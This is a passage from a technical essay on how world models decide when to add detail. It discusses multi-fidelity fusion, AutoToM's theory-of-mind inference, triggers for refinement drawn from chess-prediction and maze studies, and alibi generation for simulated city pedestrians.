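where ρ is the correlation and w is the cost of the coarse model divided by that of the fine one. With ρ = 0.9 and w = 0.01 the fraction is about 0.28. At that cost ratio, fusion is better than the fine model alone whenever the correlation is above about 0.2. If the coarse model costs a quarter as much as the fine one, the correlation has to be above 0.8.

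Filtering runs a fast model first and switches to a slower one only when the fast model's result calls for it. The system may switch because the fast model seems inaccurate or because its output suggests that a case deserves a closer look. For instance, one method for inferring hidden causes checks each candidate explanation against the fast model and passes only those that fit to the slower one. A system could do the same with inverse planning, using goals and rough rationality to narrow down why someone turned back, then simulating only the two or three explanations that remain.

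For a question about an average, fusion can be a better choice than switching because it needs no trigger and keeps the average accurate even when the coarse model makes errors that a trigger would miss. The formula above doesn't apply to a question about one worker on one morning, because there is no average to take. Co-kriging, another kind of fusion, fits a single predictive model to the outputs of both the coarse and fine models. It could answer individual queries if they resemble ones for which the system has already run the fine model.

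The guarantees that come with these methods also don't automatically apply to a world model. Peherstorfer and colleagues cover applications that run a model many times to reach one overall result, such as an average or a best design. The guarantees are about that result, and a stream of unrelated queries doesn't have one. Their survey also defines the high-fidelity model as accurate enough for the task, and no one has shown that simulations of people are that accurate.

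### How AutoToM adds variables

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) built AutoToM, a program that takes a story, sometimes with video, and a question about what somebody wants, believes or will do. It starts with a small model of the agent and enlarges it when the answer is too uncertain.

A language model first extracts the observable facts and arranges them in timesteps, each with a state of the world and something the character does or says. AutoToM then proposes a minimal model that covers only the last timestep and the mental variables the question seems to require. The language model suggests a few possible values for each variable. It also estimates the probabilities that connect them, such as how likely someone with a given goal and belief is to act as the character did. AutoToM drops values that look very unlikely and calculates the probability of each answer with Bayes' rule, so the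 method is a form of inverse planning.

Next it scores the model M on the question q:

U(M, q) = −H − 0.02 × (number of mental variables)

H is the entropy of the answer, −Σ p ln p. For a question with two possible answers, H is 0 when the program is certain and 0.693 when it gives each answer a probability of 0.50. AutoToM accepts the answer if the utility is above −0.693.

In an example about a florist, the first model gives each of the two answers a probability of 0.50. The penalty for its two mental variables is 0.04, so its utility is −0.733. This is below the threshold of −0.693, the negative entropy of an even split between two answers, so the program has to look for a better model. The threshold is fairly easy to meet, since a model with two mental variables passes once it gives one answer a probability of about 0.64.

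When a model fails, AutoToM tries adding a goal, a belief, an observation, or a variable for what the character thinks about someone else's mind. It computes the utility with each addition and keeps the best one if it raises the utility. For example, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while Noor is busy. The question is what Noor believes is in the pitcher. The first model gives the two milks equal probability, while the adjusted one gives 0.9 to oat milk, which is correct. Entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.325, far more than the 0.02 penalty for adding a variable.

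If no further variable helps and the utility is still too low, AutoToM adds the previous timestep and tries again. This is often unnecessary. In one household story with 23 timesteps, a man called Mark is looking for salmon and is about to open the microwave, and the question is whether he thinks the salmon is inside. Using only his last action, AutoToM gives its answer a probability of 0.998, for a utility of −0.074, and never processes the other 22 timesteps.

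With 30 possible sets of variables for each timestep, there are 27,000 possible models for three timesteps, too many to try. Adding one variable at a time keeps the search manageable, but it can miss variables that help only in combination. Suppose a character acts on a false belief, and the model includes neither what she believes nor what she saw. If the program adds only her belief, the belief will match the facts and might not change the answer. The program would then drop it before trying the observation that would have made it useful.

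AutoToM's score also differs from the value of computation in its timing. A system that follows Russell and Wefald estimates the benefit of a computation before running it, whereas AutoToM runs the larger model and then decides whether to keep it. The penalty of 0.02 favours simpler models, but it doesn't measure how much computation the language-model calls use. AutoToM saves computation by stopping early and reusing results that the models share.

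### What the added detail achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested AutoToM on five sets of questions about mental states, using GPT-4o as its language model. It answered 82.4% of questions correctly on average, against 63.4% for GPT-4o alone and 74.2% for the best reasoning model they tried, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The gain over GPT-4o was largest on MMToM-QA, the set that Mark's story comes from, where accuracy rose from 44.0% to 83.0%. On BigToM, a set of short stories about beliefs, accuracy rose only from 82.4% to 86.9%.

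These gains come from the whole method, including explicit Bayesian inference, and AutoToM makes about 30 model calls per question where a direct prompt takes one. To see what adaptive detail contributes, we need the versions of the program with parts removed or fixed. An earlier version of the paper, in which the full program scored 80.9%, gives both accuracy and the amount of text processed:

| Version | Accuracy | Tokens per question (thousands) |
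|---|---|---|
| Full AutoToM | 80.9% | 11.3 |
| No added variables | 76.9% | 11.0 |
| Last timestep only | 68.7% | 7.2 |
| All timesteps | 78.0% | 21.6 |
| Always goal, belief and observation | 72.0% | 15.0 |

Adding variables on demand raised accuracy by four points with almost no extra text. Adding timesteps on demand raised it by twelve points and used about 4,000 more tokens. Using every timestep nearly doubled the text and lowered accuracy by three points, so on average it would be a bad choice even with unlimited computation. A likely reason for the drop is that each added timestep requires more probabilities from the language model, and some of them are wrong. The calculation for the office worker didn't allow for this, because refinement never made a forecast worse in that example.

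MMToM-QA is an exception to the averages. On that benchmark, using every timestep was one point more accurate than the full program but took four times as many tokens. Whether the extra accuracy is worth it depends on the price of tokens.

The last row of the table is harder to interpret because its fixed model, which has a goal, a belief and an observation, is more detailed than many questions need but has no variable for what one character thinks about another's mind. Its worst result was on MuMA-ToM, which includes questions that need this variable. It scored 50.8% there, against 81.4% for the full program. On MMToM-QA it scored four points higher than the full program. Much of its poor average may therefore come from this missing variable rather than from excess detail.

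Other systems have since done better. Wizwand's leaderboard *theory of mind reasoning* lists UserHarness at 98.5% on MMToM-QA and 95.9% on MuMA-ToM. Language models have also improved without such additions. *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports scores on a test that gives a model credit for a story only if it answers every version of the question correctly. The best score in 2023 was GPT-4's 12.3, while several newer models score above 60 and people score 87.5. As models' direct answers improve, refinement has fewer errors to correct, so the 19-point gain over GPT-4o is weak evidence of how much the same method would add to a current model.

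### Confident and wrong

The decision rule depends on how much refinement would reduce an answer's error, while AutoToM measures how confident the answer is. If the coarse model is right on average, refinement reduces uncertainty (measured by entropy) and error (measured by log loss) by the same amount on average. Suppose the fine model always correctly represents whether the office worker is tired. On half the mornings it gives a probability of 0.8 that she notices the sign, and on the other half 0.1, while the coarse model always gives 0.45. Entropy and log loss then both fall by an average of 0.275 nats (0.40 bits), which is the information that the worker's fine state provides about whether she notices the sign.

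A biased coarse model can give a low-entropy forecast even when refinement would improve it greatly. An intentional description that ignores attention might give a probability of 0.95 that she notices the sign, when the right probability without any evidence about her night is 0.45. Correcting the forecast would save 0.98 nats, nearly ten times the penalty for refinement in the example above and over five times what refinement saves on the original sign query. But the entropy of the wrong forecast is only 0.20, so with two mental variables its utility is −0.24, and AutoToM would accept it without adding detail.

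AutoToM could fail on Noor's question in the same way. It got the question right because the first model's answer was uncertain. A model in which people's beliefs always match the facts might have given almond milk a probability of 0.9. That would have passed the threshold, and AutoToM would have answered without modeling what Noor saw.

Some evidence suggests that AutoToM's confidence is reasonable in simple cases. Zhang and colleagues compared its probabilities with people's judgments of characters moving around a grid, and found correlations of 0.93 for goals, 0.88 for desires and 0.73 for beliefs. GPT-4o's correlations were 0.81, 0.30 and 0.04. In a simulated household, a helper that used AutoToM to infer its partner's goal sped up the task by 27.7%, compared with 6.8% using GPT-4o, so the inferences were good enough to improve decisions. But neither result shows how often AutoToM is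 confident and wrong, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes misses a relevant mental variable.

Lowering the tolerance for uncertainty would make AutoToM refine more often, but it would do little to correct biased answers. In the pseudocode, AutoToM tries extra variables before it checks the threshold, so it considers a larger model even when its first answer is confident. But the larger model replaces the smaller one only if it has higher utility, and higher entropy lowers utility. If the first model gives a probability of 0.95 that the worker notices the sign and a better model gives 0.17, entropy rises from 0.20 to 0.46, so AutoToM would discard the better forecast.

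## How a system can tell that more detail is needed

A trigger is the signal a system uses to decide whether to refine its model for a query. An ideal trigger would fire whenever refinement improves the forecast enough to justify the extra computation. But the system can only learn the exact improvement by running the refined model, and by then it has already done that computation. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, point out the same paradox for simplified pictures of a scene. Scoring a simplification exactly requires comparing it with a simulation that includes every object, so searching for the best simplification takes more computation than simulating every object in the first place.

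A system can estimate how much more detail would improve its answer, but the estimate takes computation too. The system could first compute whether the estimate is worth making, and before that whether this first computation is worth doing, and so on without end. In practice, the system stops the regress by following some rule without checking whether the rule is worth the computation it takes, and any such rule will sometimes be wrong.

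### False alarms and misses

A false alarm is a refinement that adds more to the total loss than it removes, and a miss is a hard query that the trigger doesn't fire on. In the office example, a coarse forecast adds 0.001 nats to the loss, and refinement adds another 0.1 but removes 0.176 on each of the 5% of queries that are hard. Suppose a trigger fires on 10% of queries, including all the hard ones. It has no misses and half of its alarms are correct, but the total loss per query is 0.001 + 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.011, which is worse than the 0.0098 for never refining.

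Each false alarm wastes 0.1 nats, while each miss gives up a net gain of only 0.176 − 0.1 = 0.076 nats, and there are 19 easy queries for every hard one. A trigger that catches every hard query is therefore worth using only if it fires on fewer than 4% of the easy ones. If it catches only half of the hard queries, the limit is 2%. These limits are looser when errors matter more. If errors matter ten times as much, the average penalty is 0.089 nats per query without refinement and still 0.011 with the trigger that fires on 10% of queries.

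A system can quickly estimate the value of more computation by using the myopic value, which looks only one computation ahead. The program in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) recalculates this value at every step, so it can still keep computing for a long time.

A rule that looks only one step ahead can stop too early. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives the example of deciding whether to evacuate people before a possible tornado. Two or more simulated storms might show with enough confidence that evacuation is unnecessary, but one can't, so the rule never runs the first. *MCTS Based on Simple Regret* (2012) reports the same problem in game-playing programs, where the estimated value of a single sample is often exactly zero. A cognitive simulation with random elements would have this problem too. In one simulated walk past the new sign, the worker either notices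 it or doesn't, which hardly changes a forecast, but fifty walks could change the forecast a lot.

### Looking just ahead of the simulation

Chen and colleagues propose that people never score simplifications in advance. In their Just-in-Time model, a simulation starts with almost nothing in it and picks up objects as it goes. It repeats three steps:

- Simulate: move the simulated object forward a little.
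- Look ahead: check the real scene for anything the object is about to run into.
- Encode: add whatever turned up to the representation, and gradually forget objects that have stopped being relevant.

In one task, a ball falls through a set of obstacles. The model looks only at what lies within 25 pixels of the simulated ball, about 4% of the width of the scene. In the other, a player has to cross a maze. The model plans a route as if most of the walls weren't there, follows it until the next move would enter a wall, adds that wall, and plans again from the player's current position.

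The rival account is value-guided construal, which Ho and colleagues proposed in 2022. A construal is the simplified picture of a scene that someone plans with. On this account, people choose the construal that best balances the quality of the resulting plan against the number of objects they have to keep in mind. This is close to the ideal trigger for adding detail, but it has the regress problem, because working out which construal is best can take the same detailed planning that simplifying was meant to avoid.

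Chen and colleagues compared the Just-in-Time model with value-guided construal on data that Ho's group had collected. In Experiments 1D and 1E, people planned a route through a maze whose outer walls appeared only when they moved the mouse over them. The Just-in-Time model's predictions of which walls people would uncover correlated with the data at 0.88 in 1D and 0.95 in 1E, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal. The two accounts predicted people's memory for the walls in Experiment 1C about equally well, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93.

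They then designed a ball experiment in which the accounts make opposite predictions. Some obstacles strongly affected where the ball would land, but the ball hit them in only about half of the simulated runs. Others stood in the ball's way without affecting which of five bins it landed in. People tended to remember the second kind better. The correlation with people's memory was 0.84 for the Just-in-Time model and −0.65 for value-guided construal.

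By the standard of the decision rule, people's lookahead gives false alarms, because it adds any object the simulation runs into, whether or not the object changes the answer. This may still be sensible, since finding out whether an obstacle matters could take more work than adding it. In 40 randomly generated mazes, Chen and colleagues scored several methods on a weighted total of the computation and memory they used. They tried a wide range of weights, and the Just-in-Time model did best at most of them. Including every object from the start was better when computation counted heavily and memory lightly, probably because the Just-in-Time model has to plan again at each wall it meets. That weighting may well suit a computer more often than a person.

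Lookahead takes little computation in these tasks for two reasons. Objects affect the ball or the player only at close range, so the model has to check only a small area, and the whole scene is always visible. Neither is true of minds. A bad night can affect anything the office worker does the next day, and an observer can't directly check how she slept. Chen and colleagues suggest that a similar local search might work for imagined scenes, memory retrieval and splitting up logical problems, but they tested only static scenes with a few relevant objects.

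Lookahead could still find relevant details in an agent's surroundings. A coarse simulation of the worker's walk from the lift would take her past the meeting room, where a check of her surroundings would reveal the changed sign. The system could then add a model of her attention, but it could not detect from the corridor that she is tired.

### Measuring the cheap model's error

A system can also detect where its fast model is wrong by occasionally running a slower one and comparing the results. *Online Planning in POMDPs with Self-Improving Simulators* (He, Suau and colleagues, 2022) describes a planning program that does this. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the state of its environment.) Before each decision, the program simulates many possible futures and chooses between two simulators for each one. The slow simulator covers the whole environment.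 The fast one covers only the agent's immediate surroundings and uses a neural network to predict how the rest of the environment will affect them.

The network starts out untrained. After each run of the slow simulator, the program checks how much probability the network gave to what happened and uses this to estimate the network's error. Some prediction error is unavoidable because the environment is random, so the program subtracts an estimate of that randomness, kept deliberately low to avoid understating the network's error. It then weighs the error against λ, the extra computation a slow run requires, and gives a bonus to whichever simulator it has used less. The slow runs also train the network, so the fast simulator improves most where the program has relied on the slow one.

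With 100 simulations per decision and a moderate λ, the program used the fast simulator more and more over time, and planning sped up with no clear loss in performance. When λ was high, the program relied on the untrained network from the start, so it planned quickly but badly in the early episodes and collected little training data. After roughly ten episodes, λ = 1.0 was about as fast as the higher settings and performed much better. In other tests, He and colleagues instead fixed the time per decision, at 1/64 of a second in one domain and 1/16 in another. With a suitable λ, the program eventually outperformed planning with the slow simulator alone because it could run more simulations in that time.

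This kind of trigger can catch a model that is confident but wrong, which AutoToM's entropy test cannot. For example, if the intentional description puts the chance of noticing the new sign at 0.95 when it should be 0.45, a few dozen runs of a good attention model would reveal the error.

The system has to keep checking the network's accuracy, though. He and colleagues note that training the network on one situation can make it less accurate in another, and that the futures worth simulating change as the plan changes. Old accuracy estimates therefore go out of date, and the researchers could not bound how many runs of the slow simulator the method needs. Comparing the network with the slow simulator also takes time, so at first their program completed fewer simulations per decision than one that used only the slow simulator.

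In the office example, refining a random 1% of queries as a check would use up 0.001 nats per query, about a quarter of what perfect switching saves. It would also be a poor way to find rare errors. If one query in 1,000 is of a kind the coarse model gets badly wrong, a 1% sample includes such a query only once in every 100,000 queries on average.

The fast simulator's training data also mattered. Networks trained on the futures the program simulated while planning did better than networks trained on much more data collected by random actions. A trigger may similarly do worse if users ask different queries from the ones its designers calibrated it on. Simulating people adds another problem. The slow simulator in these experiments was correct by definition, but no simulation of a person is, so the check would have to use what people actually did. That information is available only for queries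 whose outcomes the system observes.

### Surprise at what the agent does

A system that watches an agent over time can detect from the agent's behaviour that its description of the agent is too simple. Pöppel and Kopp (2019), in *Satisficing Mentalizing*, tested this kind of trigger for adding detail. "Mentalizing" means inferring what someone wants and believes, and "satisficing" is Herbert Simon's word for accepting what is good enough.

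In one experiment, 122 people steered a figure toward an exit in up to six small mazes, producing 687 complete routes. In the "no uncertainty" condition, people saw the whole maze and a single exit. With "destination uncertainty", they saw four exits but learned the colour of each only when the figure had a clear view of it. With "path uncertainty", they saw the exit but only the part of the maze within three squares of the figure.

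All the models applied to these routes used inverse planning with the exponential formula and β = 1.5. The full model covered every combination of goal, belief about the exits (24 possible arrangements) and knowledge of the walls. The simplest model varied only the goal and assumed that the person knew everything about the maze that the observer knew. Two other models each dropped part of that assumption.

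The switching program starts with the simplest model. After each move it adds the current model's log loss, −log P(move), to a running total. If the total passes a threshold, initially 20, the program tests all the simple models on the route so far, adopts the best one, and raises the threshold by 50%. It never uses the full model. The table shows the average loss and computing time per route in each condition.

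| | Simplest model | Full model | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.8 | 29.1 | 13.1 |
| Destination uncertainty | 75.4 | 48.9 | 48.8 |
| Path uncertainty | 54.6 | 53.1 | 40.9 |
| All routes | 47.8 | 43.7 | 34.2 |
| Time per route (ms) | 1.2 | 33.2 | 2.6 |

Switching took about a thirteenth of the full model's time and made better predictions overall. Pöppel and Kopp think the full model did poorly because it allowed for so many states of mind that almost all moves looked about equally likely.

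However, some of the improvement comes from scoring the program in hindsight. Its score for a whole route is the score of the model it ends on, so the bad predictions it made before switching don't count. Someone who needed each forecast before the move would find the program less accurate than its score indicates. In one route that Pöppel and Kopp describe in detail, the program switched to the right model at step 34, and in another at step 21.

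The threshold causes these delays. A move that the model gave a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6 to the total, so it takes five such moves to set off the trigger from zero. A lower threshold would set it off sooner but would also add to the false alarms that this measure of surprise already tends to produce. When two moves are equally good, neither can have a probability above 0.5, so even a perfectly rational person's total rises by at least 0.69 with each such choice and crosses the threshold after 29 of them. Because the total can never go down, long routes tend to set off the trigger whatever the person does.

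Pöppel and Kopp also tried a measure that compares the chosen move with the most likely one:

surprise = log(1 + P(most likely move) − P(move))

This measure is zero whenever no other move was more likely than the one the person made, so ties no longer cause false alarms. It takes more computation because the program must also calculate the probabilities of the other moves, but switching still had the lowest surprise overall. Both measures can detect a problem only after the agent has done something unexpected.

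### Learning which cases are hard

A system that has answered many queries could learn to recognise the hard ones in advance. Chess is a good place to test this, because records of online games include each move and how long the player thought. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a program trained on 91 million fast online games. From the moves so far and the players' ratings, Allie predicts the next move, the result of the game, and how many seconds a person would think.

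Allie can then search for a better move by trying out possible continuations and judging where they lead. The number of continuations is a constant times the predicted human thinking time. If the constant is 10, Allie tries 10 continuations when it predicts one second of thought and 200 when it predicts 20 seconds. The researchers tested a version that averaged 50.

Allie was meant to play as well as its opponent and no better. In one study, several versions of Allie and an older program played 7,483 games against 2,412 people. With adaptive search, Allie's playing strength differed from its opponents' ratings by an average of 49 Elo points. A 49-point advantage corresponds to an expected score of about 57%. The average gap was 80 points for a version that always tried 50 continuations and 127 for one that didn't search. Adaptive and fixed search differed most against players rated around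 2500, near grandmaster level, where Allie performed at 2528 with adaptive search and 2318 with fixed search.

For a world model, though, it matters more how often Allie predicted the move a person actually made, which was 55.9% of the time with either kind of search and 55.7% without search. Search improved these predictions for players rated 2300 and above, but how it was allocated made virtually no difference. So the evidence for using predicted thinking time as a trigger comes mainly from how well Allie plays, and only weakly from how well it predicts people's moves.

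Predicted thinking time is also an imperfect guide to actual thinking time. The correlation was 0.697, and Allie tended to underestimate long thinking times. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because players make most moves in these games in under five seconds, which favors cautious, low predictions. The positions that people find hardest would then get too little search. Players also complained that Allie sometimes took a long time to move when only one move was reasonable.

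Even a perfect prediction of thinking time would not quite measure the value of refinement. People do seem to use their thinking time fairly well. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) cites evidence from Russek and colleagues that chess players think longer where further computation is more valuable. But *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) found that strong players in fast games think longest when the best move is only about a tenth of a pawn better than the next best, so choosing the second-best move after less thought would do little harm.

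Thinking time also depends on the clock, which Allie isn't given as input. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, trained two versions of a model, one with access to the clock and one without. When players had less than 5% of their time left, they moved after 1.2 seconds on average. The model with the clock predicted 1.3 seconds, and the one without it predicted 3.1. A search budget based on the 3.1-second prediction would be more than twice as large as it should be, at the moments when people calculate least.

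The clock also affects the moves. In those positions, people blundered 11.6% of the time, the model with the clock 11.4%, and the model without it 9.5%. More search would have widened that last model's gap from people by making its moves stronger. It lacked the clock, which is easy to include, so a trigger that detects a hard case may still lead to the wrong kind of refinement.

A better cheap model can also remove the need for search. Maia-3, a 2026 model that predicts human moves without any search, gets 57.1% right on Allie's test games. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, asked what search can add to it. In Matilda, Maia-3 proposes its 16 most likely moves, the chess engine Stockfish scores them by searching, and a small network uses the scores to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. Compared with Maia-3 alone, this cut log loss by only 0.5% for players rated 2500 to 2600, but by 4.3% at 2800 to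 2900 and by 21.9% above 3000. The same method in the board game Go helped to predict professionals but not amateurs. So a detailed calculation seems to improve forecasts mainly for people who calculate well themselves. (Stockfish looks for good moves and doesn't follow a player's train of thought, so this is a stand-in for cognitive simulation and not an example of it.)

Among players rated above 2800, the search scores improved the forecast most when search showed that Maia-3's top prediction was a mistake and the player chose the engine's top move instead. The scores cut log loss by 41% in those cases, but they made the forecast about 4% worse whenever players chose a move other than the engine's top one.

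Maia-3's confidence was of limited help in finding positions where search would improve its forecasts. Matilda reduced log loss by 3.1% in the quarter of positions where Maia-3 was most confident and by 2.9% in the quarter where it was least confident. Log loss is higher in the uncertain positions, so a similar percentage is a larger reduction in nats, and a trigger based on uncertainty would still do better than chance. But it would miss many confident forecasts that search could improve.

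Carlson also tested directly whether one can predict the benefit of search before searching. On 56,531 decisions by strong players, Matilda made its forecast with no search, with a normal search, and with a deep search that took about 15 times as much computation. A simple linear formula then learned to predict the gain from each option, using only what is known before any search, such as the spread of Maia-3's probabilities, the player's rating, the time left and the phase of the game. For each position the system took the option with the highest value of

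predicted gain − λ × computation

which is the decision rule for refinement with an estimate in place of the true gain. With half the computation of a normal search on every position, this captured 82% of the benefit, against 51% for spending the same amount without regard to the position. An oracle that knew the actual gains did much better still, although part of its lead came from luck that no one could have predicted.

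This is the best evidence here that a trigger can work, because it concerns forecasts of what people do and tests the trigger on players it had not learned from. However, the gains rise steeply with rating, which was one of the inputs, so part of the 82% may come from knowing which players calculate deeply rather than from recognising hard positions. Carlson presents the work as a feasibility test and leaves a working search controller for later.

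Learning a trigger does the work of the regress in advance rather than eliminating it. Someone had to search tens of thousands of positions to learn the formula. This early work is worthwhile if later queries resemble the earlier ones.

### An agent who gives no warning

Suppose a bookkeeper has kept honest accounts for eight years, about 2,000 working days, and a colleague has checked them every day. Next Friday the colleague will be away, and a large payment will come in that only the bookkeeper will see. The query is whether the bookkeeper will take any of it. The coarse description gives the bookkeeper one goal, doing the job honestly, and assigns a probability of 0.99 to honest conduct on any day.

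This forecast passes an entropy test because it has so little uncertainty. Comparing the simpler model with detailed simulations of ordinary days would only confirm that it is accurate on those days. A random check of 1% of queries would have a 1% chance of including this one.

The surprise trigger can raise a false alarm and then miss a real theft. Each honest day adds 0.01 to the total, so after 2,000 of them the total just passes Pöppel and Kopp's threshold of 20. The program then compares its models on the past behaviour and finds no reason to change, but the threshold is now 30. If the bookkeeper steals the money on Friday, the theft adds 4.6, for a total of 24.7, and the program doesn't reconsider. Pöppel and Kopp's other measure would add nothing for the honest days and 0.68 for the theft, which is below the threshold of 1.5 that they used with it.

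A learned trigger might fire if its training data included other people who were alone with money for the first time. Its inputs would need to include the situation, as Carlson's formula includes the clock, and not only this bookkeeper's record. Predicted thinking time would probably not help, because someone who decided long ago doesn't have to think on the day.

Lookahead is more promising, because it examines the coming situation instead of the past. When a coarse simulation of Friday reaches the payment, a check could detect that nobody is watching, which was never true in the eight years of evidence. Deciding which differences matter is difficult, because Friday will differ from every earlier day in countless ways, and a trigger that fired on all of them would add detail for every query. Distance determines which objects to check in a maze, but for a person the system must already know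 that being watched affects honesty and that the weather mostly doesn't.

The stakes may be the most reliable signal, since the size of the payment is part of the query. At ordinary stakes, adding detail is worthwhile only if the chance that the query is hard exceeds 57%. If an error matters a hundred times as much, that threshold falls to about 0.6%, and the system should add detail even though nothing about the bookkeeper looks unusual.

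The first refinement to try would be an intentional description that allows both honesty and theft as possible goals, rather than a cognitive simulation. Suppose that 5% of bookkeepers want to steal whenever it is safe. They behave just like the honest ones while someone checks the accounts, so by Bayes' rule the eight years of records leave the probability that this bookkeeper is one of them at 5%. Allowing for both goals raises the estimated chance of theft from 1% to about 6%, with hardly any extra computation. To improve on that estimate, a detailed simulation would need evidence of how this bookkeeper thinks when nobody is checking, which 2,000 days of checked accounts don't contain.

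## Keeping an agent consistent when detail is added

Refinement has to supply facts that the coarse model lacks. Suppose a coarse model predicts that the office worker will leave at half past five, and the query is whether she will pass the bakery on her way. The answer depends on her destination, which the model may not include. Other queries might depend on what she remembers of last week's meeting or why she is in a bad mood.

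Military modellers ran into the same problem when they linked simulations of whole battalions to simulations of single tanks. When a battalion meets a group of tanks, the simulation has to replace one object with dozens of vehicles and decide where to put them. The battalion model doesn't determine their positions, since many arrangements of vehicles correspond to the same battalion. Davis and Zeigler list this as one of the field's practical problems in *Multi-resolution Modeling and Integrated Families of Models*.

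### Alibis for pedestrians

Video games set in large cities have a similar problem. A console can't simulate every resident's day, so games often delete characters who are out of sight and create new ones when the player returns. The ones in view may turn at random at each corner. They look fine at a glance, but a player who follows one soon notices that the character has no destination.

Sunshine-Hill and Badler (2010), in *Perceptually Realistic Behavior through Alibi Generation*, proposed giving a pedestrian a destination only when the player's behaviour requires one. They start from a full simulation of the city, in which each person takes the shortest route to a building, stays for a random time and then chooses another building, with odds that depend on the kind of building she is leaving. From this they derive a simulation that needs less computation but should look the same to the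 player. When a street comes into view, the program draws a random number of pedestrians for it, each with little more than a position and a direction. If the player follows a pedestrian for long, talks to her or blocks her path, the program gives her an origin and a destination.

Sunshine-Hill and Badler call this added information an alibi. When the player pays attention to a pedestrian, the simulation gives that walking figure a goal, which is still far less than a cognitive simulation. The alibi changes nothing the player can see at the time, but it has to fit everything the player has already seen of the pedestrian, as well as the map and the habits of the population. It also must not create a pattern across pedestrians. They conclude that the program should draw each alibi at random and separately from the others, and that the chance of drawing a given alibi should equal the probability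 that it is true of someone who has behaved as this pedestrian has. They call such a draw a fair sample.

### What makes a sample fair

Suppose that 50% of the people on a street are going home, 30% to a shop and 20% to an office. The player follows one of them, who turns left at a corner where nobody going to the shop would turn left. This leaves home and the office, whose probabilities add up to 70%. A fair program therefore picks home 50/70 of the time, or about 71%, and the office 20/70 of the time, or about 29%.

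Home is the best guess for any one pedestrian, but always picking it would create a pattern across pedestrians. Ten people followed around this corner would all go home, which has a probability of only about 3% under fair sampling. No one would reach the office by this route, although some people should.

After ruling out impossible destinations, the system should also account for evidence that favours one of those that remain. If people going to the office are twice as likely to walk fast as people going home, and this pedestrian is walking fast, the weights become 0.5 for home and 0.4 for the office, and the probability of home falls to 0.56. The absence of an event is also evidence. If the office worker, whose hourly chance of leaving is 0.1 when rested and 0.5 when tired, is still at her desk after two hours, the system should draw "rested" with probability 0.76 instead of the initial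 0.5.

To find the probabilities for a whole city, Sunshine-Hill and Badler first calculate how often people visit each building, and then take into account how long each visit and each journey lasts. (The underlying model is a semi-Markov process, which is a Markov chain that stays in each state for a random length of time.) This gives P(i, j), the share of the population that is walking from building i to building j at any moment. The probability that someone is making this journey and is now on street s is

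P(i, j, s) = P(i, j) × t(s) / t(i, j)

if s lies on the shortest route from i to j, and zero otherwise. Here t(s) is the average time it takes to walk the street, and t(i, j) is the average time for the whole journey. Dividing by the total for all journeys gives the probability of each alibi for a person on that street.

The test city had about 400 destinations and 1,200 street segments, so a table of every combination of origin, destination and street segment would need 192 million entries. The program instead uses the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which starts with an origin and destination, repeatedly proposes a nearby alternative, and accepts or rejects it according to the ratio of the two probabilities. After 500 proposals, the result was close enough to a fair sample. Generating an alibi took about 9 milliseconds, and the precomputed data took up about 52 kilobytes. About 4,000 of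 the city's 20,000 residents were outdoors at any time. Generating alibis for all 4,000 would take 36 seconds, far too slow for a game, but a player follows only one or two people at once.

Sunshine-Hill and Badler measured how closely the samples matched the exact probabilities. They did not test whether players noticed a difference, though they argue that a player would have to analyse hundreds or thousands of pedestrians to tell the two simulations apart. Their full simulation is also simple, since people choose goals independently of one another and the time of day has no effect. Nobody has comparable rules for deriving the odds that a real person has a particular memory or motive.

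A language model can invent memories and motives without any such rules, but the results may be heavily biased. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) reports simulations of US presidential elections in which language models voted as invented people. The more of each voter's description a language model had written, the further the results moved from the real ones and toward the left. With the most invented detail, the Democratic candidate won every state in the simulation. The same drift appeared in simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections, and when different language models played the voters. *The Personality Trap* (2026) similarly found that generated populations lean toward people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

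Small biases can add up to a drift of this size. If each invented detail multiplied the odds of a Democratic vote by 1.1, ten details would turn an even split into 72%. Fairly drawn details would leave the average forecast unchanged, as with the office worker and the new sign. So if invented biographies shift the forecast for a large group, either the biographies were drawn unfairly or the coarse forecast was biased. Comparing both forecasts with actual election results can show which is the case.

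A game needs only one destination for each pedestrian, but a forecast about a real person has to allow for every place she might be going. If the way home passes the bakery and the way to the office doesn't, the probability that she passes it is 0.71. A system that drew a single destination would answer 1 or 0. Davis and Zeigler describe the same choice for battalions, where an analyst can pick one arrangement of the vehicles or run many and average the results. For the pedestrian, an average over 100 fair samples would usually be within about 0.05 of the right answer. Battalions are harder because commanders concentrate their forces on purpose, so a modeller who spreads the vehicles evenly will get the odds wrong.

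### When the system forgets what it invented

Samples that are each drawn from the correct distribution can still contradict each other. Suppose the system draws a destination for the pedestrian, discards it to save memory, and draws again for the next query. If the two possible destinations have probabilities 0.71 and 0.29, the draws will differ with probability 2 × 0.71 × 0.29, or about 0.41. Davis and Zeigler describe the same problem in military simulations, where splitting a battalion into tanks, merging them and splitting them again makes the tanks jump around in physically impossible ways. Once anyone has seen the first answer, it counts as a past observation, and the second sample must be conditioned on it.

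Sunshine-Hill and Badler deal with this by continuing to simulate an area after the player leaves, until everyone there would have moved on and the player would expect a new crowd. The program can also freeze the area and simulate the missed time if the player comes back. This is enough for strangers, but if the player remembers where a certain pedestrian lives, the game has to store that information too.

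Language models can have the same trouble with hangman, where a host thinks of a word and another player guesses its letters. In an exchange reproduced in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026), Gemini 3 responds that its secret word doesn't appear anywhere in the conversation and that it has been picking words to fit the blanks. A host can choose the word late without anyone being able to tell, as long as it answers each guess with exactly the right probability given the earlier answers. But a careless host may end up with a pattern that no word fits. The paper argues for a private working memory where the model could write its word down.

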